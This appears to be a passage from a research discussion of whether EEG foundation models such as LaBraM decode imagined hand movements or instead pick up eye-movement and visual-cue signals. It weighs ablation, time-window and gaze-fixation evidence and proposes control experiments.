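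The LRP maps raised a suspicion about LaBraM that its accuracy had not, but they could not identify the source of the signal. Region ablation tested the suspicion more directly. Removing the motor electrodes hardly affected LaBraM on the PhysioNet data, but this could show only which sensors mattered. Of the three designs, moving the window came closest to testing a cause, because the networks, people and preprocessing stayed the same. Accuracy fell when the window excluded the arrow's onset.

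None of these experiments broke the link between the instructed hand and the direction of the cue. Suppose people glance towards the cue on 90 per cent of trials and away from it on the rest, and a network decides only by the direction of the glance. The network would be right 90 per cent of the time when the cue is on the same side as the hand, but only 10 per cent of the time when it is on the opposite side. A network that uses only the hand signal would do equally well in both cases.

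In an experiment of this kind, reported in *Effects of Gaze Fixation* (Meng, Wu and colleagues, 2022), 14 people controlled a brain-computer interface by imagining movements while they fixed their gaze on the same side as the target, on the opposite side or on a central cross. Accuracy did not differ significantly between conditions. This suggests that people can control such a device without help from their eyes, although a study of 14 people could miss a moderate effect. The study predates LaBraM and REVE, so it doesn't show how those networks would behave.

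Researchers can check existing recordings by training a classifier on the eye channels alone. *Impact of Stimulus Features on the Performance of a Gaze-Independent Brain-Computer Interface* reports this check for a device that decodes shifts of attention. The eye channels gave 63.0 per cent accuracy on average. Most participants were at or slightly above chance, but two exceeded 90 per cent, so the average alone would have been misleading. If the eye channels gave chance-level accuracy on the Korean University data, that would suggest the frontal relevance reflects noise cancellation. High accuracy would show that the channels carry information about the label, but not that the network uses it.

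Several conclusions remain uncertain because the same electrodes record eye and brain signals. The successful LaBraM runs may have used signals from the cortex that moves the eyes, the edge of the hand area or muscles, all of which can reach the temporal electrodes. In the cue study, a visual response is the better explanation for the Korean data, because a difference after 0.1 seconds is too early for most eye movements, which usually begin around 0.2 seconds after a target appears. On the Dreyer data, the visual response and eye movements coincide, and Trocellier and colleagues do not report gaze measurements.

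Keeping the eyes still would remove only part of the uncertainty. People can attend to one side of a screen without looking at it, and the attention study decoded these shifts of attention from electrodes at the back of the head. To rule out both eye movements and attention, an experimenter would have to vary the side of the cue independently of the imagined hand, or give the instruction with a sound that has no direction.
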